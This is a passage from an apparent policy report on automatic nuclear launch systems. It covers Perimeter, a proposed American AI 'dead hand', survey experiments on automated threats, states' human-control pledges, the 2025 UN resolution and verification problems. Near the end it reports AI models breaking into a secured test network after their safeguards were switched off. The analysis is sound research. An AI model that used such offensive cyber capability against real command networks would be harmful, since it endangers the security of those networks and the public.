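Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, took this reasoning to its limit. The 1960 passage reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014) describes an imaginary $10 billion device, buried deep underground and wired to hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded in the country, the device would destroy all human life. Kahn wrote that, apart from the possibility of coding errors, this would seem to be the ideal way to deter a direct attack.

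Herman Kahn thought nobody should build a doomsday machine. According to a paper from the Hudson Institute, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The doomsday machine does very well on the first four criteria but fails badly on control. If deterrence failed, the machine would kill "too many people" and "too automatically". Kahn had once worried that mentioning the idea might lead some colonel to order one, but was surprised that everyone he spoke to rejected it.

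Kahn also described a Homicide Pact Machine, which would automatically destroy only the enemy and leave the enemy to destroy the machine's owner. It is much closer to this report's definition of a doomsday machine, since it could use an ordinary arsenal. Kahn observed that policymakers found it less bizarre because they preferred being killed by the other side to being killed by their own equipment. He thought this made it more dangerous.

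Schelling imagined a "little black box" for forcing an opponent to *do* something. The box contains a roulette wheel that spins once a day, and each spin has a small, known chance of starting total war. The owner demonstrates that nobody can stop it until the opponent complies. The owner runs the same risk as the opponent, so the odds have to be low. Elsewhere in the chapter, Schelling uses the example of a 1% chance per week, which would add up to about a 10% chance of disaster after ten weeks and 41% after a year. In a footnote, he adds that a more automatic box may be less risky, because the opponent has less reason to prolong the contest by testing the owner's nerve.

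Like this box, any automatic launch system that can misfire exposes both sides to a continuing risk of war. But nobody has chosen the size of that risk, and the enemy may not be able to end it by giving in.

How much credibility a machine would add is also uncertain. *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) cites work by Rose McDermott and colleagues on revenge, a motive that may lead people to retaliate even when they gain nothing by it. If attackers expect this, they already have good reason to believe that a nuclear attack on a country's cities would bring nuclear retaliation. A machine would then add more credibility to threats that are hard to believe coming from a person, such as a threat to start a nuclear war over conquered territory.

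### A reason to wait

Yarynich and Zheleznyakov gave Thompson a more reassuring account of Perimeter. Thompson, as quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, reports that the Soviets built the system "to deter themselves". Leaders who were certain of retaliation would not have to launch on an uncertain warning. Zheleznyakov said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads".

Suppose a satellite reports five incoming missiles. A leader who thinks the first explosion will make retaliation impossible has to decide within minutes whether to believe the report. A leader with Perimeter could switch it on and wait. If the report was false, no warheads would explode and the system would do nothing. If it was true, the surviving missiles could still be launched after the leader was dead.

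This account fits the known design, since Perimeter's sensors detected explosions, not missiles in flight. However, the people who gave it were looking back after more than twenty years, and one had helped build the system. They had good reason to prefer a flattering explanation. The Soviet Union and then Russia also kept the ability to launch on warning. Perimeter could still send a launch order after an attack, but it couldn't protect the silos, so a leader who waited might still lose many missiles. Perimeter gave leaders the option of waiting, but there is no public evidence on whether it made them more likely to wait.

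A state that does not have to launch quickly might also calm its rival. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling examined how a small initial chance of surprise attack could grow as each side feared what the other feared. A rival that knew Moscow felt no pressure to shoot first would have less reason to shoot first itself, but a system kept secret from that rival could not reassure it.

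The American proposal for a dead hand shows how easily a designer could lose this benefit.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

*America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, August 2019) argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving the president too little time to respond. It quoted a RAND engineer who said a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might reach the command network with little warning.

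Lowther and McGiffin considered four ways for the United States to deal with shrinking decision time, three of which did not involve automation. The country could build forces better able to survive a first strike, adopt a policy of attacking first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike, or station missiles near its rivals until they agreed to negotiate. The fourth option was a command system based on AI. The president would choose responses in advance, and the AI would detect an attack, pick the matching response and direct the forces to carry it out. Lowther and McGiffin wrote only that such a system "may be necessary", and said that their main concern was the shrinking decision time, whichever remedy the country chose.

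Unlike Perimeter, their system would act on "its own assessment of the inbound threat", without having to wait for an explosion. That might save silo-based missiles from destruction, but it would also leave launch on warning to a machine alone. False alarms like those of 1979 and 1983, which would not have set off Perimeter's sensors, could set off this system.

Under the 2024 article's more detailed proposal, a newly elected president would go through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up warning and show the president the response chosen for the most similar attack. In automatic mode, it would authorise that response itself. Several algorithms of different designs would interpret the data, and a person would step in if their results differed. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell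 the adversary that the switch had been made.

Lowther and McGiffin say that this design avoids giving AI authority over the decision because the president has already made it. But the president would have decided only how to respond to a certain kind of attack, and a machine would judge whether such an attack had occurred. In automatic mode, the design therefore meets this report's definition of an automatic launch system. Requiring several algorithms to agree would catch some errors, but algorithms trained on the same simulated attacks could make the same mistakes.

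Horowitz was quick to reply, telling Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, that the United States could tolerate shorter warning times because it would always be able to retaliate. Lowther and McGiffin had already objected that a second strike comes only after a first has landed. That is true, but an automatic launch would not stop the incoming warheads either. It could only save American weapons from those warheads or make an attack less tempting.

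Horowitz also worried that "the Petrov of the future doesn't use his judgment", or that there would be no Petrov. Field describes an experiment with pilots who had said they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning unless something else confirmed it. In simulations they trusted it anyway, then reported confirming evidence that had not existed. Manual mode has this problem too, since a president who sees an earlier choice on the screen might just approve it.

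O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputed the premise that the new weapons leave less time. He argued that Russia's Avangard glider is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile on a long flight, so leaders would have more time, though they would know less about where it would land. This contradicts Singer's later estimate, though the two may have different flights in mind. O'Brien also pointed out that Poseidon could hardly reach Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska. He agreed that submarine-launched cruise missiles could threaten Washington, but said they had done so for decades.

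O'Brien also objected that a machine would have to rely on unreliable data. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a computer that mastered Go, a board game in which both players can see every piece. In a war, the enemy would feed false information to American sensors and then start destroying them. O'Brien doubted that a machine would cope with this better than people do, and thought cheaper measures could protect the ability to retaliate. He suggested mobile command posts, mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft, and sealed letters of last resort for submarine commanders.

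### Would an automated threat work?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the credibility motive with three survey experiments in Britain. They theorized that a threat controlled by a computer should be easier to believe, because a computer will carry out even a suicidal launch unless somebody has programmed it not to.

The scenario is set in 2030. Russia, still led by Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version Putin would make the final decision, while in the other Russian AI would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order and, in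 the automated version, that the system is switched on.

Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed this red line. They also said how much they would support British forces crossing it.

| Sample | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons | Support for crossing the red line |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Lower with automation; strong opposition rose from 10.9% to 20% |
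| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | Slightly lower, but not statistically significant |
| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | About 39% in both versions | About 9 percentage points lower with automation |

Each member of the public read one version, chosen at random. Because a real system might include an override, the second survey dropped a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. This weakened the contrast between the versions and made the test harder. There were too few members of parliament to split into groups, so each read both versions in random order.

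The public found the automated threat more believable in both surveys. In the first, people were also over 13 points more likely to expect Russia to use a nuclear weapon *by mistake*, but the members of parliament did not think automation made an accident more likely. A reputation for accidents might discourage a government from building such a system, but it could also help with coercion, since fear of an accident is another reason to back down.

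It is harder to explain why the politicians were less willing to defy the automated threat when they were no more convinced that Russia would carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have been less sure of their estimates because the machine was unfamiliar, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The difference in willingness could also be due to chance. Its p-value is about 0.02, but the researchers compared the two versions on three questions. If automation had no effect on any of them, up to 6% of such surveys could still produce at least one result this strong.

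The experiments also tested whether the threats caused a backlash against the country making them. In *Out of the Loop* (2025), Schwartz and Horowitz report that the automated threat made the public see Russia as more dangerous than an ambiguous threat that did not mention nuclear weapons. It also made people more willing to increase military spending and less willing to give up British nuclear weapons. But the final paper found no significant difference on these measures between the automated threat and the explicit threat that Putin controlled. The backlash therefore seems to come mostly from making an explicit nuclear threat, whether or not it is automated.

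Because people are randomly assigned a version to read, a survey like this can show that one detail changes their first reaction, but not what a cabinet would do after days of debate involving allies and military advisers, with its own cities at risk. Even in the first survey, between 42% and 47% of people supported crossing the red line. Schwartz and Horowitz later called the effects "meaningful but modest" in War on the Rocks.

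Participants in the scenario also knew from two countries' intelligence agencies that the machine existed and was running, which would be very hard to establish in a real crisis. The results apply to an explicit public threat, made in an acute crisis by a country that has built something similar before, when the target has no doubt about the machine. *Out of the Loop* itself refers to "a limited set of circumstances". The surveys provide no evidence about a system the target doesn't know about, and little about one whose existence the target doubts.

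### The mistake in Dr. Strangelove

In Kubrick's film, the Soviet Union has secretly switched on its doomsday machine. A single American bomber, sent by a rogue commander, sets it off before the Soviet leader has revealed it, as Ellsberg recalls in *Omnicide*. Dr. Strangelove complains to the Soviet ambassador that the whole point of the machine is lost "if you keep it a secret!"

A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows when he is right. Suppose that over 10,000 years under present conditions, a state without an automatic system would suffer ten deliberate nuclear attacks and would itself launch by mistake five times after a false warning. A known automatic system would reduce the attacks to six, but it would also have some chance of going off by itself.

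| Situation | Attacks on the state | Mistaken launches by its leaders | False triggers | Total nuclear wars in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automatic system | 10 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| Known system, fairly reliable | 6 | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| Known system, unreliable | 6 | 5 | 10 | 21 |
| Hidden system, leaders still launch on warning | 10 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| Hidden system, leaders more willing to wait | 10 | 2 | 1 | 13 |

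If leaders behave as before, a known system lowers the total only if it reduces the yearly chance of attack by more than its own yearly chance of false triggering. Here the reduction is four in 10,000. A hidden system cannot deter attacks, because nobody can fear something they don't know exists. It can lower the total only by making its owner less likely to launch by mistake, and that reduction must exceed the risk of a false trigger. In the table, three fewer mistaken launches outweigh one false trigger.

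A government could almost never prove that its system passed this test. To show with 95% confidence that false triggers happened less often than four times in 10,000 years, it would need about 7,500 years without one. It would also have to guess how much the system reduced attacks.

The table treats all nuclear wars as equally bad and assumes that the risks stay constant. A state might instead switch the system on only in a crisis, as the Soviet Union apparently planned to do. That would leave less time for a false trigger. But a crisis is also when conventional bombing is most likely to cut telephone lines and somebody is most likely to set off a single nuclear weapon by accident. RAND lists a false indication of attack from Russia's Dead Hand as one of three scenarios for a mistaken launch.

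Secrecy adds a danger that the table leaves out. A rival that doesn't know about the machine can't know to avoid triggering it. The rival might use one nuclear weapon against a command bunker, expecting the damage to stop there, and set off a launch of everything the other side has left. The hidden machine could turn a limited nuclear war into an all-out one, having done nothing to deter the first attack.

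The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret in the 1980s, which fits the restraint motive better than the deterrence motive. When Thompson told James Woolsey, a former CIA director, about the system, Woolsey replied, according to ABC News, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." He may not have known about it, or he may not have wanted to admit that he did. Lowther and McGiffin offer some evidence for deterrence, writing that after the United States learned of Perimeter, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not directly target Soviet leaders. They don't say when this happened, but if they are right, Perimeter may have begun to deter the United States once it knew about the system.

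### Reasons for keeping the secret

The most practical reason for secrecy is fear of countermeasures. Schwartz and Horowitz think that states are very unlikely to share the source code of an automatic launch system, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. The same fear applies to a system without software. An enemy that knew Perimeter checked for a working line to the General Staff might kill the people at the other end and try to keep a false line open, or aim its first missiles at the silos of the command rockets.

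But this explains only why a state would hide how the machine works. The state could announce that the machine exists and still conceal the sensors, codes and locations, much as states admit to having missile submarines without revealing where they are. A state would need other motives to hide the machine's existence.

One reason to hide such a system is embarrassment. A government that disclosed an automatic launch system would be admitting that it had made its own people's survival depend on a machine, and perhaps that it did not trust its officers. Field quotes Tom Nichols, a professor at the US Naval War College, who concluded from Perimeter that the Soviet high command "was just that crazy". Allies might also object. Kahn thought many people would regard building a doomsday machine as the most provocative thing a country could do short of attacking, and he expected the Soviet Union to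 answer an American machine by rushing to build its own.

Secrecy can also be a habit. Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans in the 1960s, writes that the few officials who know about such plans keep quiet to protect their security clearances, access and chances of later consulting work. A system that starts in a classified programme can therefore stay secret without anyone deciding that it should, because no one inside has much to gain from disclosing it. It isn't publicly known which of these reasons mattered most in Moscow, but habit alone could explain much of the silence.

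### Pretending to have one

A state could also claim to have an automatic launch system that doesn't exist. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that if such systems help with coercion, a bluff would offer some of the benefit without the risk of a malfunction. The target might give way just because there was a reasonable chance that the claim was true.

In the illustrative numbers, a bluff that the rival half believes might reduce attacks from ten to eight. With five mistaken launches and no false triggers, the total would be 13 nuclear wars instead of 15. But if the rival believed the claim and built a real machine in reply, with three false triggers in 10,000 years, the total would rise to 16, and both countries would be less safe than if there had been no bluff.

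The bluffer also has to be convincing. Schelling wrote that someone who wants to frighten a companion in a rowing boat has to rock it, because "just saying that I may turn us both over is unconvincing". A government could stage a test, but foreign observers could not tell whether a person had approved the launch, just as they could not with the Soviet test of 1984. Schwartz and Horowitz think a claim to have such a system would be easier to believe from a leader who was losing a war or was known to distrust the army. A leader caught lying would find it harder to convince others of a true claim later.

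Governments can also be vague about whether they have an automatic system, which may give them some of the deterrent effect while avoiding most of the embarrassment. Medvedev's taunt in 2025 committed Russia to nothing, but it still made headlines around the world.

A rival has good reason to want evidence whether the machine is real but hidden or only a bluff. If it is real but hidden, the rival faces a risk of false triggering that it doesn't know about, and its war plans may rest on a false belief about what would happen after a limited strike. If it is a bluff, the rival may abandon an ally, spend money on countermeasures or build a dangerous machine of its own in response to a system that doesn't exist. A state that had no such system and no wish to bluff would also gain from being able to prove it. But refusing to let anyone check would not show that a state was hiding a machine, because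 every nuclear power has ordinary reasons to keep foreigners away from its command network.

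## What have the nuclear powers promised about human control?

Promising that people will stay in control is the easiest way for a state to reassure its rivals. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly made some such promise, while Israel and North Korea apparently have not. None of the seven explicitly mentioned automatic launch systems, and their wording differs so much that a system prohibited by one state's promise could be allowed under another's.

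### How the first promises came about

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American advisory body, recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". McGuire, who worked with the commission, then suggested at the White House that the United States should rule out AI for nuclear decisions. He told ChinaTalk that Defense Department officials found this "weird" and asked why anyone would use AI that way. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the main public statement of American nuclear policy, did include a sentence on human control, which McGuire said went in "almost because they had bigger fish to fry". If he remembers this correctly, few people fought over the wording, which may help explain why it is so broad.

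The United States, Britain and France used similar words in a joint paper for that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where members assess how well the treaty is working. Vaddi said the United States worked for a couple of years to get a comparable statement from China, and the one that Biden and Xi made in November 2024 was much shorter. He counts it as a win "when you get the same sentence on two readouts of a meeting", but he wouldn't call it an agreement.

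### Eleven wordings and one machine

A test case helps show how much each promise demands. Suppose a leader in a crisis switches on a machine like the Dead Hand that Surikov designed, with fixed rules and no AI, and then dies in a nuclear attack. The machine sends the launch order by itself, so although a person chose to activate it, nobody decided to launch when the order was sent.

The table shows which of the five functions (warning, decision support, the employment decision, transmission and execution) each promise covers, and whether the promise would rule out this machine. The wording comes from a fact sheet that the Arms Control Association last reviewed in July 2026, and the Russian text is an unofficial machine translation. No government is known to have explained how its promise would apply to this machine, so the last column relies on the ordinary meaning of the words.

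| Promise | Key words | Functions covered | Does it rule out the machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | The employment decision; the others are unclear | Probably |
| United States, Britain and France, joint paper, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | All five | Probably |
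| United States, Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | For "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on starting or ending nuclear use, a human stays "in the loop" | All five | Yes |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The employment decision | Not clearly |
| US Congress, section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 | AI should not compromise "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use | Transmission and execution | No, because the machine uses no AI |
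| China, arms control white paper, November 2025 | Humans take "ultimate responsibility" and "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | None by name | Not clearly |
| India, statement in Geneva, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | The employment decision | Not clearly |
| United States, national report, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use | All five | Yes |
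| Russia, national report, 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | None by name | Not clearly |
| France, national report, 2026 | Refers back to the joint paper of 2022 | All five | Probably |
| Pakistan, submission to the UN | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The employment decision | Not clearly |

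The fact sheet lists no promise from Israel or North Korea. Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly publish a policy on who controls them. North Korea's silence is more worrying, because its 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. The law may only mean that officers have standing orders to fire, but it is hard to reconcile with a promise that someone will decide when the attack happens.

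### Why "informing and executing" covers more than "the decision to use"

A government could keep the promise that Biden and Xi made while automating almost everything around the decision to use nuclear weapons. Software could judge whether an attack was under way, rank the possible responses and leave out the option of waiting, as long as a person chose from the list. The government could also replace the missile crews with machines.

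The longer formula closes both gaps, because "informing" covers warning and decision support, and "executing" covers sending the order and carrying it out. It assumes that a person makes the decision in between. The posture review makes this explicit by referring to decisions "by the President", while the joint paper refers only to "sovereign decisions".

The American version is also stricter than the joint paper because someone in the loop has to authorise the action, whereas "involvement" might mean little more than watching a screen. It applies "in all cases", and to ending nuclear use as well as starting it, so it is broader than the limit McGuire would set, which covers only the first use.

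But the broad formula requires a human only for "critical" actions, and Su and colleagues find that states have not clearly defined which actions must stay under human oversight. Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help interpret vast streams of data (Kimball 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). This use is compatible with American policy if a person checks any output that informs a presidential decision. An officer who passed on everything the software reported would also satisfy the wording, but would add very little protection.

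The 2026 American report leaves out the 2022 policy's phrase "all actions critical to". Read literally, the new sentence might require only one human somewhere in the process of informing the president and one in carrying out the order. The phrase may have been cut just to shorten the sentence, and the Arms Control Association treats the new wording as reaffirming the 2022 policy.

### Can a leader decide in advance?

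A leader who built the test machine could argue that the Biden–Xi wording covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that a human made that decision by switching on the machine, which then carried it out. Lowther and McGiffin defended their proposed American dead hand in much the same way.

As in their proposal, the machine would still judge whether an attack had occurred. That counts against the leader's reading, because judging whether an attack is real is a large part of deciding whether to retaliate. But it is unclear whether "control over the decision" includes that judgment, and India's promise is unclear in the same way.

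The gap is wider if a government thinks that having a human on the loop counts as human control. Su and colleagues point out that each country has its own understanding of human control, which might mean a human in the loop, a human on the loop or something else. If a human on the loop is enough, a machine that launches unless the leader cancels within ten minutes might count as under human control, even if the leader is dead and cannot cancel.

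China's white paper adds little protection against such a machine. Its stated purpose is "to prevent unauthorized actions", but a machine the leader has switched on is authorised, and the leader has arguably taken "ultimate responsibility" for what it does. The quoted sentence is about weapons systems in general, and it describes what states should ensure, not what China has done with its own nuclear forces.

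Russia's promise is easiest to reconcile with the test machine, perhaps because Russia already has Perimeter. In its national report, Russia also promises "strict oversight" by the highest military and political leaders, who could claim to exercise it by deciding when to switch the system on. If Yarynich was right about the bunker, the duty officers supply the human judgement. In the translation Kimball quotes, Russia also calls its approach "an immutable constant" in the face of technological progress. Russian officials presumably see no conflict between Perimeter and the promise. If so, the promise describes what Russia already does and may not restrict it.

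Pakistan's word "meaningful" could matter, because it is hard to say that a leader has meaningful control over the response to an attack if the leader threw a switch days earlier without knowing what the attack would look like. Pakistan also joined the United States, Britain and France in endorsing the Blueprint for Action, the outcome of a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea. The blueprint repeats the three countries' 2022 formula and calls it "especially crucial", so Pakistan has backed a broader principle than the one in its own submission.

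Section 1638 is limited in a different way, because it covers only AI. It would apply to a trained model that judged whether the capital had been destroyed and then sent the launch order, but not to a box of relays that did the same thing. It is the only promise in the table that a legislature has passed, but Congress wrote it as a statement of policy about what AI "should not" do. The stricter American wording, which isn't limited to AI, appears in documents that a later president could replace without asking Congress.

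No government has specified when the human must act. A rule requiring a person to authorise each launch after an attack is detected would rule out the test machine, whatever technology it used. The American phrase "in the loop" comes closest to such a rule.

### The United Nations vote of December 2025

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a Mexican proposal, published as *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) calls it the Assembly's first attempt to deal with the risks of AI in nuclear command.

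The resolution, which is not legally binding, has four operative paragraphs:

1. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology".
2. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that command systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to volunteer information about how they put this into practice.
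3. It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures.
4. It puts the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session, in autumn 2026.

The first paragraph applies to any command system, so it covers the test machine. But it does not specify what control and oversight require, so a state could again cite the leader's control of the switch. The second paragraph addresses machines starting a nuclear war much more explicitly, but it applies only to systems that use AI. A state with a fixed-rule launch system could therefore truthfully publish the requested policy.

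The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents, and says China, India and Pakistan abstained. Four of the six nuclear-armed opponents had already promised some form of human control themselves or did so a few months later.

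The United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command systems. The objection is accurate in that the preamble mentions that AI might help verify disarmament, but not that it might catch a false alarm. Yet several countries with similar complaints did not vote against the resolution. Australia wanted more on the opportunities and voted in favour. So did Switzerland, which thought the text could have explained more fully how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan abstained, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), a machine transcript of the committee that handles disarmament.

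The missing benefits therefore probably don't explain the three "no" votes on their own. Mennesson and Harjani think the nuclear powers wanted to avoid the expectations about their behaviour that even a non-binding resolution can create. The second paragraph would also have invited them to report how they apply their promises. The United States also objected more broadly to UN involvement in AI. It voted against a separate resolution on military AI, which passed 167 to 5, and told the committee that the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" for the technology, as Klare reports.

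China gave reasons similar to those of the other nuclear powers but only abstained. Pakistan argued that the resolution left out dangers from AI outside the command network and overlooked differences in how nuclear states run their command systems and how much they disclose about them. The first objection has some force, since AI used to hunt for submarines is one such danger.

The preamble attributes the "informing and executing" formula to Britain and France alone, although the United States had signed the same paper in 2022. The Trump administration repeated most of the wording in the US national report of May 2026, indicating that it still accepted the formula.

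### Why Russia rejects "meaningful human control"

Russia objected to the common vocabulary in a December 2024 comment to the UN on military AI in general. It accepted human control as an important constraint and regarded the human decision-maker as responsible for any use of force. But it opposed using "meaningful human control" in international agreements because the phrase has no clear definition in international law. It rejected "context-appropriate human control and judgement" for the same reason, and also rejected terms such as "predictability" and "explainability". It said people could exercise control in several ways.

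A year later Russia applied the argument to nuclear weapons. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), another machine transcript, the Russian delegate said that states did not yet share an understanding of artificial intelligence or human control, so any commitment built on those terms would be speculative and open to many interpretations. Russia also thought it counterproductive to separate AI from the wider nuclear balance, and wanted nuclear-armed states to discuss the subject mainly among themselves.

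Russia is right that the terms are unclear. Even Switzerland, which voted for the resolution, complained that it ignored what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons. Much of the vocabulary comes from negotiations over autonomous weapons, where the typical question is whether a person can stop a drone from hitting the wrong target. Su and colleagues say that applying principles from those negotiations to nuclear weapons is contentious. A missile launch is harder to supervise than a drone strike because nobody can recall the missile.

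However, Russia's own promise is also vague. "Decisive role" and "strict oversight" are no better defined than "meaningful human control", so Russia can decide what they mean. If Russia only wanted precision, it could have proposed a definition, such as requiring a person to authorise every launch after a warning. It may have avoided a precise rule because one might raise awkward questions about Perimeter. But Russia also objects to terms like "meaningful human control" for ordinary weapons, so its nuclear forces may not be the main reason.

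### The worry about human decisions

Many non-nuclear states want to abolish nuclear weapons, and they have a different concern. A government that promises that only humans will decide to use the weapons seems to accept that humans may decide to use them. A nuclear war would kill as many people if a president started it after careful thought as it would if a machine started it, but a rule about who gives the order could make the weapons look like a responsibly managed part of national defence.

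This worry shaped the wording of the UN resolution. Each of its first three operative paragraphs contains the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", which makes human control a temporary measure. The preamble adds that reducing nuclear risks is no substitute for disarmament. According to the UN transcript, Mexico's delegate said when introducing the draft that it had to be understood with the expectation of complete nuclear disarmament. Mexico strongly supports the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans any use of them, whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

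Egypt voted for the resolution but regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition on disarmament to win over the nuclear powers. In the words of the United Nations transcript, those powers "still elected to turn their back". Equatorial Guinea's delegate, speaking about a different resolution at the same meeting, said that no nuclear weapons were responsible or acceptable. These delegates fear that governments will treat human control as enough, though none of them objected to it.

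A government can support both aims without contradiction, because keeping machines out of the launch decision would reduce one danger for as long as the weapons exist. The concern makes more sense as a prediction about politics, since nuclear powers might use an easy promise about AI to deflect pressure for harder ones about their arsenals. The vote is weak evidence against this prediction, because the nuclear powers would not support even the easier promise when it came from the UN.

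### The 2026 review conference and what followed

At the treaty's 2026 review conference, the United States, Russia and France mentioned human control in their national reports. But the conference ended without consensus, as the previous two had, so the treaty's members adopted no joint commitment on AI or human control. The only promises were still those each state had made in its own words.

Kimball heads the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for disarmament. He blames the five recognised nuclear powers for weakening the draft, saying they forced out passages that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to hold urgent discussions. The last version called on them only to engage in "constructive dialogue". At the conference, the United States said it had proposed talks among several countries on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear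 testing. The talks could have covered AI as part of risk reduction, but Kimball thought the offer was too vague to lead to much.

Efforts outside the treaty have had similar trouble. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI. An early draft would have asked other governments to adopt the "informing and executing" formula, but the published version has no nuclear language. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that UN members and campaign groups met in Geneva for three days in June 2026 to discuss military AI, the first such meeting under UN auspices. Kimball called the exchanges inconclusive.

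Experts from the five recognised nuclear powers met online in June 2024 to discuss AI and nuclear weapons. But in July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle of human control into practice. The states had not agreed on what the human must do, or on how another state could check that a human was involved.

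## Could anyone verify that no hidden automatic launch system exists?

Nobody could verify that a state has no hidden automatic launch system as confidently as inspectors can verify the number of missiles at a declared base. Inspectors can go to the base and count the missiles. To confirm that no automatic launch system exists, they would have to rule out every place where one might be and be able to recognise one if they found it.

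Recognising a hidden automatic launch system may be harder than searching for it. The Dead Hand that Surikov designed and the Perimeter that Yarynich described would have used much the same sensors, radio links and command rockets. The difference was that Dead Hand's sensors could trigger the rockets directly, while Perimeter's could only trigger permission for officers in a bunker to fire them. That difference might be only one circuit, a few lines of code or a page of instructions in a safe.

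Most of the equipment also has legitimate uses. The same rocket can relay an order from a president or a machine, and commanders want to know where nuclear weapons have exploded even if no computer acts on that information. An inspector could therefore find every component of an automatic launch system in a country that has no such system.

A launch system can also be switched on after an inspection. The Soviet General Staff planned to switch Perimeter on only in a crisis, so an inspector who found such a system off in peacetime would learn little about whether it would stay off. Inspections might also stop in a crisis. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, a study of how states have checked nuclear agreements since the 1960s, Baker (2023) points out that START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, let either side suspend almost all verification while it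 dispersed its forces. Neither government would accept limits on moving its missiles out of danger. A treaty on launch systems would probably need a similar exception, which would apply when a leader was most likely to switch the system on.

### What a rival would learn by looking

To confirm that no machine can order a launch, an inspector would have to know how launch orders travel, what authenticates them and what happens when a link fails. An enemy planning a decapitation strike would want the same information. Missile inspections pose less of this problem, because knowing how many warheads a missile carries does not help anyone stop it from launching.

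AI has probably made this worse. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on the hardest simulated company network the British institute had built to test AI hackers. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no deliberate weak path for the models to find. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure, and that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

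The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access than intended. A nuclear command network is also much more isolated than a company's, but an inspection would remove some of that isolation. A rival that had seen the software, or just a diagram of the network, could build a copy and keep attacking it with AI models for as long as it liked, including models released after the inspection. No model had broken into even the institute's small, weakly defended network before April 2026, so a government deciding what to show in an inspection would have to guess what AI could do with the information several years later.

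AI helps defenders too. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. A state could use AI to search its own command software for flaws before letting anyone else see it. In the long run, this might leave less for a rival to discover. But militaries change nuclear systems slowly because each change needs testing, and some weaknesses, such as the location of an antenna, can't be fixed with software. For the next few years at least, AI gives governments another reason to refuse inspection.

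### The pledge to stop aiming missiles

The United States and Russia have already made a nuclear promise that depended on what was stored in computer memory. In January 1994, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced that they would direct the "detargeting" of their long-range missiles by 30 May. According to the text in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994), "those missiles will not be targeted".

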